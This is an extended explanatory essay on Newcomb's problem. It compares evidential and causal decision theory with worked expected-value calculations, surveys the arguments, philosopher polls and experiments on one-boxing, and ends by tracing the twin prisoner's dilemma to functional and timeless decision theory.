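# One-boxing, two-boxing and the case for functional and updateless decision theories

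## Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories of choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what she believes and wants. A reliable predictor has forecast an agent's choice and used the forecast to set the payoffs before she chooses. Two rules that both seem sensible lead to opposite choices, and philosophers have argued since 1969 over which to give up. They have developed the rules into two general theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Functional and updateless decision theory are newer rivals, whose defenders think that EDT and CDT each get some problems of this kind wrong.

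In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever money she finds. Earlier, a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box and left that box empty if it expected her to two-box. The predictor has been right about nearly everyone. It has now gone, and nobody will touch the boxes again until she chooses. She knows all of this except which forecast the predictor made.

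William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through their mutual friend Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, and later called the evening "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002). Nozick discussed the puzzle in his dissertation and then in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", the 1969 paper that made it famous. Martin Gardner introduced it to the general public in his "Mathematical Games" column in *Scientific American* in July 1973. So many readers wrote in that Gardner passed the letters to Nozick, whose reply fills most of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both.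 The other 22 proposed to cheat or rejected the set-up as impossible.

### Expected utility and dominance

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. Writers on Newcomb's problem usually assume that utility is proportional to money, so they measure it in dollars. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a ticket that has a one in ten chance of paying $50, and otherwise pays nothing, has an expected utility of 0.1 × 50 = 5.

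To work out such an average, the agent divides the possibilities into states of the world, which exclude one another and together cover every case. An act and a state jointly settle an outcome. With the contents of the opaque box as the states, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

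Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column. One act dominates another if, with the states held fixed, it is better in some states and worse in none, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing here. An agent who sees this seems to need no probabilities to choose.

Dominance reasoning, however, is safe only when the states are independent of the acts. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If he will pass, he would rather have had fun (utility 5) than have studied (utility 1). If he will fail, he would still rather have had fun (−2 against −8). Not studying therefore dominates. But he is 90% confident of passing if he studies and only 20% confident if he does not, so studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has −0.6. The dominance argument fails because it treats whether he will pass as already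 settled, when his choice helps settle it.

"Independent" has two relevant senses. The conditional probability of a state S given an act A, written P(S | A), is P(S and A) divided by P(A), or the share of the A-cases in which S also holds. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if P(S | A) equals P(S), so that learning of the act gives no evidence about the state. It is causally independent if doing the act has no influence on whether the state obtains. The student's states are not independent in either sense. The contents of the opaque box are causally but not probabilistically independent of the agent's choice, which has no effect on what the predictor put there but is excellent evidence about it.

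Nozick at first considered the rule that dominance applies only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. He gave it up because of cases like this one, which he retells in Gardner's column. A man knows that his father is either S, who died young of an inherited disease, or T, who did not carry the gene for it. The gene also inclines its carriers toward scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but he picks baseball because becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die in his thirties. Nozick thought this reasoning "perfectly wild" because the man's paternity is already settled, whatever his career would reveal about it. He concluded that dominance fails only where acts influence states, and that it therefore holds in Newcomb's problem.

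Some of the trouble lies in how one draws up the table. The same column also prints a version whose states are the predictor's success and failure:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

With these states, neither act dominates. The states are probabilistically independent of the acts, because the predictor is about as likely to be right about a one-boxer as about a two-boxer. But they are not causally independent of the acts, because if the million is already in the box, taking both boxes makes the forecast wrong. The right table therefore depends on which kind of independence is required. Schwarz's textbook explains that requiring probabilistic independence gives EDT and requiring causal independence gives CDT.

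### Evidential decision theory

According to EDT, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news. She imagines learning that she has performed it and asks how well off she should then expect to be. In symbols, with U for utility and the sum running over all the states S:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

This formula gives correct answers even when the states depend on the acts, because the weights change from act to act. The same calculation gave the right answer in the student example.

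Let r be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the agent makes. If she one-boxes, she gets $1,000,000 with probability r and nothing otherwise. If she two-boxes, she gets $1,000 with probability r, and $1,001,000 with probability 1 − r. Hence:

V(one-box) = 1,000,000r

V(two-box) = 1,000r + 1,001,000(1 − r) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r

The two values are equal when 2,000,000r = 1,001,000, or r = 0.5005, and one-boxing has the higher value for any more accurate predictor. At r = 0.99, one-boxing has a value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the same figures for that accuracy, although it misprints the first as $999,000 in one place.

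The definition gives P(S | A) no value when the agent is already certain that she will not do A, because calculating it involves dividing by P(A), which is then zero. An agent who was certain that she would two-box could not evaluate one-boxing, so she would two-box because it was the only option she could evaluate. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that EDT leads to one-boxing unless the agent is certain at the outset that she will two-box.

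### Causal decision theory

CDT is the theory that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. David Lewis gave it one of its best-known forms in *Causal decision theory* (1981). He began with what he called dependency hypotheses. Each of these is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She assigns every hypothesis K a probability, works out how good her act would be if K were true, and takes the average:

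U(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

Apart from K replacing S, this differs from the formula for EDT in one respect: the probability is P(K), where EDT would have P(K | A). The agent does not revise her opinion of how the world stands to fit the act that she is considering. In Newcomb's problem two hypotheses matter, that the opaque box is full whatever she does and that it is empty whatever she does. Call the probability of the first q. Then:

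U(one-box) = 1,000,000q

U(two-box) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever the value of q. An agent who thinks the box is as likely full as empty (q = 0.5) calculates an expected $501,000 for two-boxing and $500,000 for one-boxing. An agent who knows that she follows CDT, and trusts the predictor to know it too, will put q near zero. If she sets q at 0.01, the figures are $11,000 and $10,000. She still takes both boxes, even though she is almost certain to leave with only $1,000.

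The theory can be formulated in other ways. In a letter to Lewis in 1972, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed weighting each outcome by the probability of a conditional, such as "if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing". Since taking one box would not change the prediction, this conditional is exactly as probable as a one-boxing prediction. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978 and named the two rival quantities "value", which measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and "utility", which measures how well the act serves the agent's ends. The entry on *Causal Decision Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these versions and another by Brian Skyrms, and reports that they all recommend the same acts wherever their background assumptions hold.

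Yudkowsky and Soares use a more recent notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that makes the contrast with EDT easy to see. It is a graph with arrows from causes to effects. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition has arrows to her act and to the prediction. The prediction has an arrow to the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the act both have arrows to the money she ends up with. The correlation between her act and the contents follows the arrow from her act back to her predisposition, then the arrows forward through the prediction to the contents.

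Pearl's do operator represents an intervention that sets one variable in a causal graph directly. To apply do(one-box), one sets the act to one-boxing, removes the arrow leading into it, and recalculates only the variables downstream. The act affects how much money the agent receives but not what is in the box, so P(full | do(one-box)) and P(full | do(two-box)) both equal q. With a 99% accurate predictor, however, the ordinary conditional probabilities P(full | one-box) and P(full | two-box) are 0.99 and 0.01. An evidential decision theorist maximises expected utility given A, while a causal decision theorist maximises it given do(A). In everyday choices, where an act is correlated only with things it causes, the two expectations are equal, so both theories recommend the same act.

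### How good the predictor has to be

Popular versions of the story feature a godlike predictor, but CDT and EDT disagree even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. CDT favours two-boxing at every accuracy r, while EDT favours one-boxing whenever r is above 0.5005. Many of Gardner's one-boxing readers had worked out that cutoff and saw no puzzle left. The cutoff depends on the prizes. If the opaque box may hold M dollars and the transparent one holds K, it is ½ + K/(2M), which is still only 0.55 when the large prize is ten times the small one. It would also change if the agent's utility were not linear in money.

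Nozick doubted that intuitions follow the formula. He presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right 60% of the time, even though EDT at that accuracy values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000. The statistician Radford Neal disagrees in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). He expects that many people would still one-box at 60%, and points out that philosophers routinely discuss the problem with a predictor who is 90% reliable. Neither man offers data on this, but the theories conflict whatever people would choose. A modестly accurate predictor also has the advantage that it could exist, as Neal argues with a worked example.

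### What makes a case a true Newcomb problem

Ordinary-looking stories can meet the description, so it matters which of them make the two theories conflict. Neal lists thirteen conditions. A few only describe the scene, saying that the choosers are human beings, that the predictor's examination does not harm them or tamper with their thinking, and that they keep the money in whatever they take. The others do more to preserve the problem.

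- The choosers come from a group in which some people one-box and some two-box, and in which some think hard about it. If everyone were perfectly rational they would all choose alike, and prediction would be trivial.
- The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot look directly into the future.
- It makes its forecast and fills the boxes before the agent sits down to decide, and nothing can alter the contents afterwards. She then has ample time to think.
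- She is free, in the everyday sense, to reconsider and to come to a different conclusion from the one she walked in with.
- The predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. (This one is for simplicity, and Neal allows that the two rates could differ somewhat.)
- The agent has good evidence about the whole arrangement, including the predictor's accuracy, and does not know the forecast.
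- Nothing else that she knows should change her probability that the forecast is right, given the choice she makes.
- She cares only about the money from this one episode, and equal sums matter equally to her. She has no reputation to build for a later round and no concern for the predictor's purse.

The condition about what else she knows is the easiest to break without noticing. The predictor's record is a frequency among other people, but EDT's formula uses the agent's own probability, given everything she knows about herself. If the record is 90%, she might suspect that she belongs to an unusual tenth of people whom the predictor cannot read. That suspicion is harder to maintain if the record is 99.99%. Very high accuracy is therefore useful for weakening this suspicion, rather than for making the expected-value calculation favour one-boxing.

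Random choice can also violate the condition. In Neal's example, everybody chooses at random, half of them one-boxing with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart without error. It is right 80% of the time if it forecasts the likelier choice for each group. But an agent who knows that she has settled on 0.8 can infer that it has forecast one-boxing and that the million is therefore there. An evidential decision theorist would then want both boxes too, so the conflict disappears. Nozick had ruled this out by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects a random choice. Neal finds the stipulation unmotivated and suggests a weaker condition for such cases, which requires only that the agent's overall probability of a correct forecast remain unchanged. In the standard problem, she has little reason to choose at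 random, because each of the usual arguments favours one choice outright.

When all the conditions hold, the two theorists agree on the facts, including the payoffs and the predictor's record. They agree that the agent's choice does not change where the money has already been placed, and that she should maximise expected utility. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, located the difference in the standpoint from which an agent assesses her possible acts. From the evidential standpoint, she holds fixed what she has already learned and lets her opinion of the forecast vary with the act she is considering. From the causal standpoint, she holds fixed everything her act cannot influence, including the forecast. The dispute is therefore about which facts a chooser may hold fixed while she compares her options, a question that applies to much besides the forecast.

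## Why one-boxers and two-boxers still disagree

Before Nozick published the problem in 1969, he tried it on friends and students. Almost all thought the answer was obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was, and each half thought the other was being silly. Jack Spencer quotes Nozick's account of this in *Newcomb's Problem*, his review of a 2018 essay collection with the same title. The two sides still disagree, although they now know each other's arguments very well. Each side accepts most of what the other says but rejects one step of the other's argument.

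### The case for taking both boxes

Two-boxers argue from dominance. The contents of the boxes are already settled, so taking both pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. Nearly all one-boxers accept this, but they reject the two-boxers' further premise that an agent should prefer whichever act does better on every hypothesis about what she cannot influence. Evidential decision theorists think this principle ignores the evidence that the agent's act gives her about the contents.

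Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), traced the disagreement to two kinds of conditional. The one-boxer is moved by an indicative conditional: if I take one box, I will be a millionaire, and if I take both, I will not. The two-boxer is moved by a counterfactual: if I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer than I will be after taking both. Both are true in Newcomb's problem. Lewis had to exclude "back-tracking" counterfactuals, which reason from an imagined act to the different past that would have led to it. Someone who allows them can say that if she were to one-box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be rich.

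In his 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce called an act's value as news its auspiciousness and its value as a means its efficacy. A chooser may feel torn in Newcomb's problem because auspiciousness favors one-boxing and efficacy favors two-boxing. Joyce held that efficacy should decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reason: a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* is the standard statement of EDT, had denied that the distinction matters to someone who is still deliberating. He argued that such a person "makes the news" and so has no need to rank his options separately as news and as acts. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, an experimental study, quotes both men.

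Joyce also told the story without boxes, in a version he adapted from J. H. Sobel. A rich psychologist stops you on a Monday on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He tells you that last Friday he predicted whether you would take it, and that he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he expected you to refuse. The payoffs are the same, but one-boxing now means turning down a thousand dollars in the hope of finding that a deposit went through three days ago, which looks a good deal stranger than leaving a box behind.

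### The friend who can see into the box

Two-boxers often add a witness to the problem. In the version that Slate printed, the boxes have glass backs and the chooser's wife sits behind them, where she can see inside. Whether she sees the million or an empty box, she hopes he will take both boxes, and he can work this out without hearing from her. She wants what he wants and knows everything he knows, as well as what is in the boxes, so it seems perverse to go against the advice he knows she would give.

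Nozick used a similar case in Scientific American (1974) against Kalelkar, one of Gardner's readers. Kalelkar had suggested that the intuition behind two-boxing might mislead us, as intuition does about electrons passing through a double slit. Nozick asked him to suppose that the far side of the box is transparent and somebody has been staring into it for a week. On Kalelkar's view, this should be a significantly different decision problem, but Nozick thought it was not.

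An evidential decision theorist can reply that the right choice depends on the chooser's evidence. Once the wife has seen the money, her husband's choice tells her nothing more about it, so EDT applied to her information also favours taking both boxes, but he has not seen the money, and his choice is still evidence for him. This reply is consistent but has an awkward consequence. A follower of EDT knows that she would take both boxes if she learned that the opaque one was full, and also if she learned that it was empty, yet she takes only one if she doesn't know. Suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate about her choice whether or not she looks first. She then expects $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she does not, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. Two-boxers find this absurd. Other one-boxers may also reject EDT's advice here. Spencer, for example, describes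 an approach of Preston Greene's that recommends one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent.

The friend's advice carries weight because she compares outcomes with the contents of the boxes held fixed, and a one-boxer can ask why anyone should compare them that way. Huw Price and Yang Liu ask this in the collection that Spencer reviews. If causation depends partly on a deliberating agent's point of view, then the agent may count as causing the million to be there, and CDT itself recommends one box. If causation is fully objective, they find it "mysterious" why it should decide what is rational. Spencer replies that causalists can argue for the connection in two steps. First, rationality requires an agent to maximise her expectation of an option's actual value. Second, that value is whatever would result if she took the option. She can then tell that two-boxing has the higher actual value,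 by $1,000, without knowing either amount. Spencer allows that the second step still needs a defence, and a one-boxer would object to that step.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known argument on the other side began as a taunt. If two-boxers are so smart, why ain't they rich? Set out in premises, it runs:

1. People who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.
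2. Everybody can foresee this before choosing.
3. The people in the two groups had the same opportunities.
4. If, among people with the same opportunities who want only money, one way of choosing foreseeably leaves them richer than another, it is the more rational way to choose.

It follows that one-boxing is more rational. Two-boxers accept the record and accept that it was foreseeable. Their usual reply is to deny that the opportunities were the same. Lewis wrote that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million, because by the time they chose there were no millions to be had. "The riches were reserved for the irrational." He quoted the moral that Gibbard and Harper had drawn in 1978: if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrationality will be richly rewarded. (Lewis preferred "pre-rewarded", since nobody thinks the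 irrational act causes the prize.)

Joyce's causal decision theorist also admits that she would have been better off as the one-boxing type, and she may well wish she were. But that is a wish for good news about herself, and it gives her no reason to refuse the $1,000 she is offered.

Lewis frankly addressed whether this should satisfy a one-boxer. He asked whether everyone must accept Gibbard and Harper's moral, whatever theory of rationality they hold. If so, a predictor ought to be able to punish followers of EDT just as the ordinary one punishes followers of CDT. Lewis therefore imagined the predictor announcing that from now on he will leave the million only if he predicts the choice that EDT rejects. If EDT rejects neither choice, he will never leave it.

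Let *p* be the agent's probability that the million is there if she one-boxes, and *q* her probability that it is there if she two-boxes. Under EDT, the expected value of one-boxing is 1,000,000*p* and that of two-boxing is 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing if *p* is greater than *q* + 0.001 and two-boxing if *p* is less than *q* + 0.001.

- Suppose that EDT rejects one-boxing. The predictor then leaves the million for expected one-boxers, so *p* is close to 1 and *q* close to 0. But with those values EDT favours one-boxing.
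- Suppose that EDT rejects two-boxing. Now *p* is close to 0 and *q* close to 1, and EDT favours two-boxing.
- Suppose that EDT is indifferent. The predictor never leaves a million, so *p* and *q* are both about zero, without the gap of 0.001 that a tie needs.

Every case ends in contradiction, so there can be no predictor who rewards choices that EDT advises against. If he convincingly announces that he rewards a choice, that choice becomes good news, and EDT then recommends it. An objector had proposed a way out in which the agent is certain from the start that she will do whatever EDT recommends, and so gives one-boxing a probability of zero, which leaves *p* undefined. Lewis replied that someone who is already certain what she will do is no longer deliberating.

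Lewis concluded that the argument from riches ends in a standoff. Two-boxers can still think that the one-boxers' money proves nothing, though they cannot claim to be surprised by the outcome. One-boxers can still think that the money proves something, because on their conception of rationality an agent can never be sure, when she chooses, that the irrational choice is the one that comes with the million. Bales (2018) also argues, in *Richness and rationality*, that the argument leads to deadlock, and he lists Terry Horgan with Lewis as holding this view.

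### Did both groups have the same opportunities?

Ian Wells reopened the matter in 2019 by asking which people one ought to compare. Imagine 1,000 choosers, half of them one-boxers, facing a predictor who is right 99% of the time about each group:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 one-boxers | 495 people get $1,000,000 | 5 people get nothing | $990,000 |
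| 500 two-boxers | 5 people get $1,001,000 | 495 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Across the whole population, one-boxers are on average $979,000 richer. But two-boxers did better by $1,000 both among the 500 people whose opaque box was full and among the 500 whose box was empty. A two-boxer can say that only the comparisons within these two groups are between people with the same opportunities. She can then ask the one-boxers their own taunting question, why they are not richer.

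Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT who edited the 2018 collection, agrees that a fair comparison has to control for opportunities, but he thinks two-boxers control for the wrong ones. He distinguishes two kinds, which Spencer explains. A person has a C-opportunity to get a prize if she gets it because of what she does, or if she would have had at least a real chance of getting it had she acted differently, so only people whose box was full ever had a C-opportunity to get the million. She has an E-opportunity to get a prize if her confidence that she will get it varies with what she currently intends to do. While deliberating, every chooser becomes more confident of getting the million as she leans toward one box, even if her box is empty. So long as the predictor is reliable but imperfect, all 1,000 choosers therefore have the same E-opportunities, and on his view the fair comparison is the one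 in the right-hand column.

Spencer doubts that equal E-opportunities are equal opportunities in any sense that matters. If they were, one could improve people's opportunities by deceiving them. Convincing poor Americans that hard work will make them rich would give them the E-opportunity of wealth, even if none of them could escape poverty. He also thinks it plain that someone choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 is better placed than someone choosing between nothing and $1,000. Spencer seems right about the ordinary meaning of "opportunity", but this will do little to persuade a committed one-boxer, because the original dispute is now about how to count opportunities. Wells holds the contents of the box fixed and asks what the agent could have got, while Ahmed lets the contents vary with her choice.

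The two-boxer can also question whether wealth is the right measure. Gallow (2021), in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the debate as a dialogue between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Chloe arrives at a new causalist theory, on which the sign of a rational chooser is the wealth she creates in the long run rather than the wealth she has. This fits Newcomb's problem well enough, since the predictor supplied the one-boxer's million and her own choice only cost her $1,000.

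The reply about opportunities is harder to use in other cases, such as Spencer's Frustrating Boxes. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in B if it expected her to take A, and in A if it expected her to take B. If it expected her to take the envelope, it tossed a coin to decide which box got the $100. An agent who thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box values each at $50, so under CDT she should not take the envelope. But people who take A or B almost always get nothing, and people who take the envelope always get $40. By Spencer's reckoning they all had the same C-opportunities and the same E-opportunities, so a causalist cannot reply that the envelope-takers had better opportunities. Joyce has tried to resist arguments of this kind by requiring an agent to reach a psychological equilibrium before she acts. Spencer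 is not persuaded, because an agent at fifty-fifty has reached it and CDT still forbids the envelope. This does not make one-boxing right, because a person could accept the riches argument here, where opportunities are equal on both counts, and still reject it in Newcomb's problem, where they are not.

### One-boxers who do not follow EDT

EDT provides the most prominent argument for one-boxing in the philosophical literature, but many one-boxers reject the theory. Some of them evaluate something that comes before the act instead of the act itself.

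David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), held that if having a disposition is in a person's interest, it is rational for her to act on it. His main concern was keeping promises, but being disposed to one-box is also in a person's interest when a predictor is involved. Derek Parfit (2001) objected that it could be rational to give oneself a disposition and still be irrational to act on it. Two-boxers similarly argue that an agent in Newcomb's problem has good reason to make herself a one-boxer before the predictor makes its forecast, but that this doesn't determine what she should do afterwards.

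Edward McClennen (1990) defended resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the best plan available and carries it out even if another act later looks better when considered afresh. Christopher Meacham (2010) examined a rule under which an agent does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the outset. Neither rule depends on the idea that an act is valuable for the news it provides.

Wolfgang Spohn (2012) claimed that causal decision theorists should one-box. He thought the agent's model of her situation should include the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause her act. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to those causes. If the agent treats them as part of what she is deciding, her decision causally influences the prediction, and one-boxing has the better effects. Most causal decision theorists disagree because they treat the agent's state of mind as already given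 when she chooses an act. Reuben Stern, in Ahmed's collection, also argues that the right choice depends on how a causal graph should represent agency.

Nozick later proposed, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), that an act be judged by a weighted sum of its causal and evidential values, partly because people have both causal and evidential intuitions about Newcomb's problem (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). With the standard prizes and a predictor that is 99% accurate, the evidential value of one-boxing is $979,000 higher than that of two-boxing, while the causal value of two-boxing is only $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing. Anyone who gives the evidential value more than about a thousandth of the total weight will therefore take one box.

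### What philosophers choose

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, has twice surveyed professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem. Its *Preliminary Survey results* for 2009 show that 21% of the 931 respondents accepted or leaned toward one box, 31% toward two, and 47% were in the category "other". Its *Survey Results* for 2020 show 31% for one box, 39% for two and 31% for "other", out of 1,071 answers.

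Most of the apparent rise in support for both views between 2009 and 2020 comes from how PhilPapers counted. The 2009 category "other" included people who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. The 2020 percentages leave out 714 such people. Including them lowers the 2020 figures to about 19% for one-boxing and 23% for two-boxing. The 2020 survey also covered a much wider range of departments and made it easier to endorse more than one answer. PhilPapers warns against comparing its main 2020 results with those of 2009.

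A better comparison uses the 2020 answers from departments like those in the earlier survey. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a blog post that breaks the data down by field, reports that 28% of 470 philosophers in those departments favored one box and 43% favored two. About 39% of those who took a side were one-boxers, compared with 40% in 2009. On this evidence, opinion hardly changed in eleven years.

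Specialists lean much further toward two boxes. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered in 2020, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two. The blogger, a firm one-boxer, thinks they are "astonishingly wrong" and looked for fields that favoured one-boxing. Only ancient Greek and Roman philosophy (17 respondents) and aesthetics (14) did, and these samples are too small to support a conclusion. The specialists' majority is also hard to interpret. They may favour two boxes because studying the arguments showed them that two-boxing is right, because people who already find causal reasoning natural tend to enter the field, or because they learned decision theory from teachers who find it natural. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

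### What other people choose

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects the early studies of non-philosophers, all of which found majorities for one-boxing. In a larger tally of Gardner's readers than the one in his column, 483 of 652 took one box. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Larsson found 17 one-boxers among 19 participants. Shafir and Tversky (1992) made the predictor a computer program working from a database so that people wouldn't imagine their choice could alter the earlier prediction. Of their 40 participants, 65% still took one box. They attributed this to "quasi-magical" thinking, in which people act as if they could influence the outcome without believing that they can.

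The new study ran two experiments on Americans recruited online, using a game-show version of Joyce's story in which the contestant takes or refuses $1,000. In the first, 84 of 99 participants refused the money, which is the equivalent of one-boxing (85%). In the second, 61 of 92 took it, so 66% were two-boxers. The researchers had changed three things in between:

- They added a sentence saying that the machine gathers information about contestants before the show and bases its prediction on that.
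- They checked comprehension with four questions instead of two. The original pair had asked only about cases in which the prediction was right, and the new set also covered wrong predictions.
- They recruited on a different platform, Prolific in place of Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

Three things changed at once, so nobody can say for certain which of them mattered. The researchers suspect the questions, because Shafir and Tversky had also ruled out backward causation in their text and still found a one-boxing majority. They propose that people tacitly treat a near-perfect correlation as causal, and that asking about wrong predictions stops them from doing so. The questions may also have done more than clear up this confusion, because someone who has just worked out what she would win in each case has more or less drawn up the two-boxer's table and may simply be following it. The samples are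 another weakness, since in both experiments the researchers excluded about 71% of recruits for failing attention checks or comprehension questions.

If the explanation is right, the choices of many ordinary one-boxers give little support to EDT, since CDT also recommends one box to a person who thinks her choice affects the contents. Dilip Ninan had made a similar point in 2014, arguing that an agent ought to give at least a little credence to the idea that her choice has such an influence, and that CDT may then recommend one-boxing. Suppose that the prizes are the standard ones, and that an agent has credence *c* that her choice fixes the contents and otherwise takes them to be independent of it. One-boxing gains her $999,000 in the first case and loses her $1,000 in the second, so CDT favours it if *c* is above 0.001.

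The answers of the two-boxers in the study are not much better evidence for CDT. The researchers asked participants to imagine waking after a night out with no memory of their choice, and to say which choice they would rather discover they had made. Joyce's two-boxer would hope to learn that she had refused the $1,000, since that would mean she was almost certainly rich. In the second experiment, only 5 of the 61 two-boxers gave that answer, and the other 56 preferred to learn that they had taken the money.

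## The prisoner's dilemma against a twin: functional decision theory

The dispute over Newcomb's problem also arises in cases without a predictor, where two people who reason alike cannot communicate. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT with such a case, a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. The table shows the agent's winnings, and her twin's are symmetric.

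| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Both players know that they reason in the same way and weigh the same considerations. Neither player's choice has any effect on the other's.

A follower of CDT defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. A follower of EDT cooperates, because her cooperating is evidence that her twin will too. A follower of FDT also cooperates, but for a different reason. She regards herself and her twin as following a single course of reasoning, and she asks how it should conclude. If the reasoning leads to cooperation, both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000, whereas if it leads to defection, both defect and she gets only $1,000.

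The payoffs in the table are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure, with the twin in the predictor's place. Defecting is like taking the transparent box, since it adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. The agent gets the million only if her twin cooperates, just as the chooser in Newcomb's problem gets it only if the predictor expected her to one-box. In both problems she has no influence over whether she gets the million, but her choice is excellent evidence about it. The predictor acts before she does, while the twin may act at the same moment or later, but this difference changes neither the payoffs nor her evidence.

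EDT's cutoff from Newcomb's problem also applies here, so EDT favours cooperating whenever the probability that the twin makes the same choice as the agent is above 0.5005. Given Lewis's argument, anyone who wants to take both boxes but cooperate with a twin has to find a relevant difference between the problems or change one of her answers.

The case for cooperating is easiest to see when the twin is an exact copy. Two copies of a deterministic program could run light-years apart in identical simulated rooms, receiving identical inputs. If one copy writes a word on its wall, the other writes the same word, although no signal could have crossed the distance in time. A copy that tried to make the two walls differ would fail, because the other would try the same thing. Only two of the four outcomes in the table are then possible, since either both copies cooperate or both defect. A copy that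 reasons "even if the other cooperates, I do better by defecting" is considering an outcome that the set-up rules out.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still defect. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature rule out every act except the one the agent will perform, so to consider any other act, she must imagine the world being different in some way. The causal decision theorist imagines the smallest difference, in which the agent's act and its effects change, and sees no reason to change the distant copy's act as well. FDT's defenders think this is the wrong difference to imagine, because it has two runs of the same program producing different outputs.

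### From superrationality to timeless decision theory

The idea that similar reasoners should choose as one is best known as "superrationality", the name the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave it in his 1985 book *Metamagical Themas*. He argued that if a symmetrical problem has a rational answer, all rational players will find it and choose alike. They can therefore ignore the outcomes in which they choose differently and ask only whether it is better for everyone to cooperate or for everyone to defect. The argument works only among players who accept it. A player who cooperates against an opponent who rejects it and defects gets the worst payoff in the table.

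Gary Drescher developed a related view in *Good and Real* (2006), where he argued that an act can be a means to an end it does not cause. Yudkowsky and Soares name him among those who had explored ideas like theirs. Neither superrationality nor Drescher's looser notion of means and ends gives an agent a procedure it could apply to any problem.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) tried to supply one by extending Pearl's causal graphs. He imagined two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both set to multiply 678 by 987. They display their answers at the same moment, so neither can affect the other. Somebody has inspected every transistor in both machines and knows that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but has not worked out which. She gives each answer a probability of one half on each screen.

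An ordinary causal graph gives the wrong probability here. She already knows the full physical state of both machines, so the graph treats any remaining uncertainty about one screen as independent of her uncertainty about the other. It therefore gives a probability of one quarter to Mongolia showing 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. Nobody sensible would bet on that probability. She might gladly pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186, but she would not pay ten cents for one that wins $100 if the screens disagree in this way.

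Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents the observer's uncertainty about arithmetic, which inspecting the hardware does not remove. He does not mean that the number physically acts on the machines.

Yudkowsky then treated decisions the same way. Suppose Andy's mind runs on a computer. Experimenters copy him at seven in the morning, present the copy with Newcomb's problem, and fill the opaque box according to what the copy does. At eight they let Andy himself choose. An observer should expect the two choices to match for the same reason she expects the screens to match, so her graph needs a node for the output of Andy's decision process, with arrows to both choices. Yudkowsky held that Andy should use this graph too.

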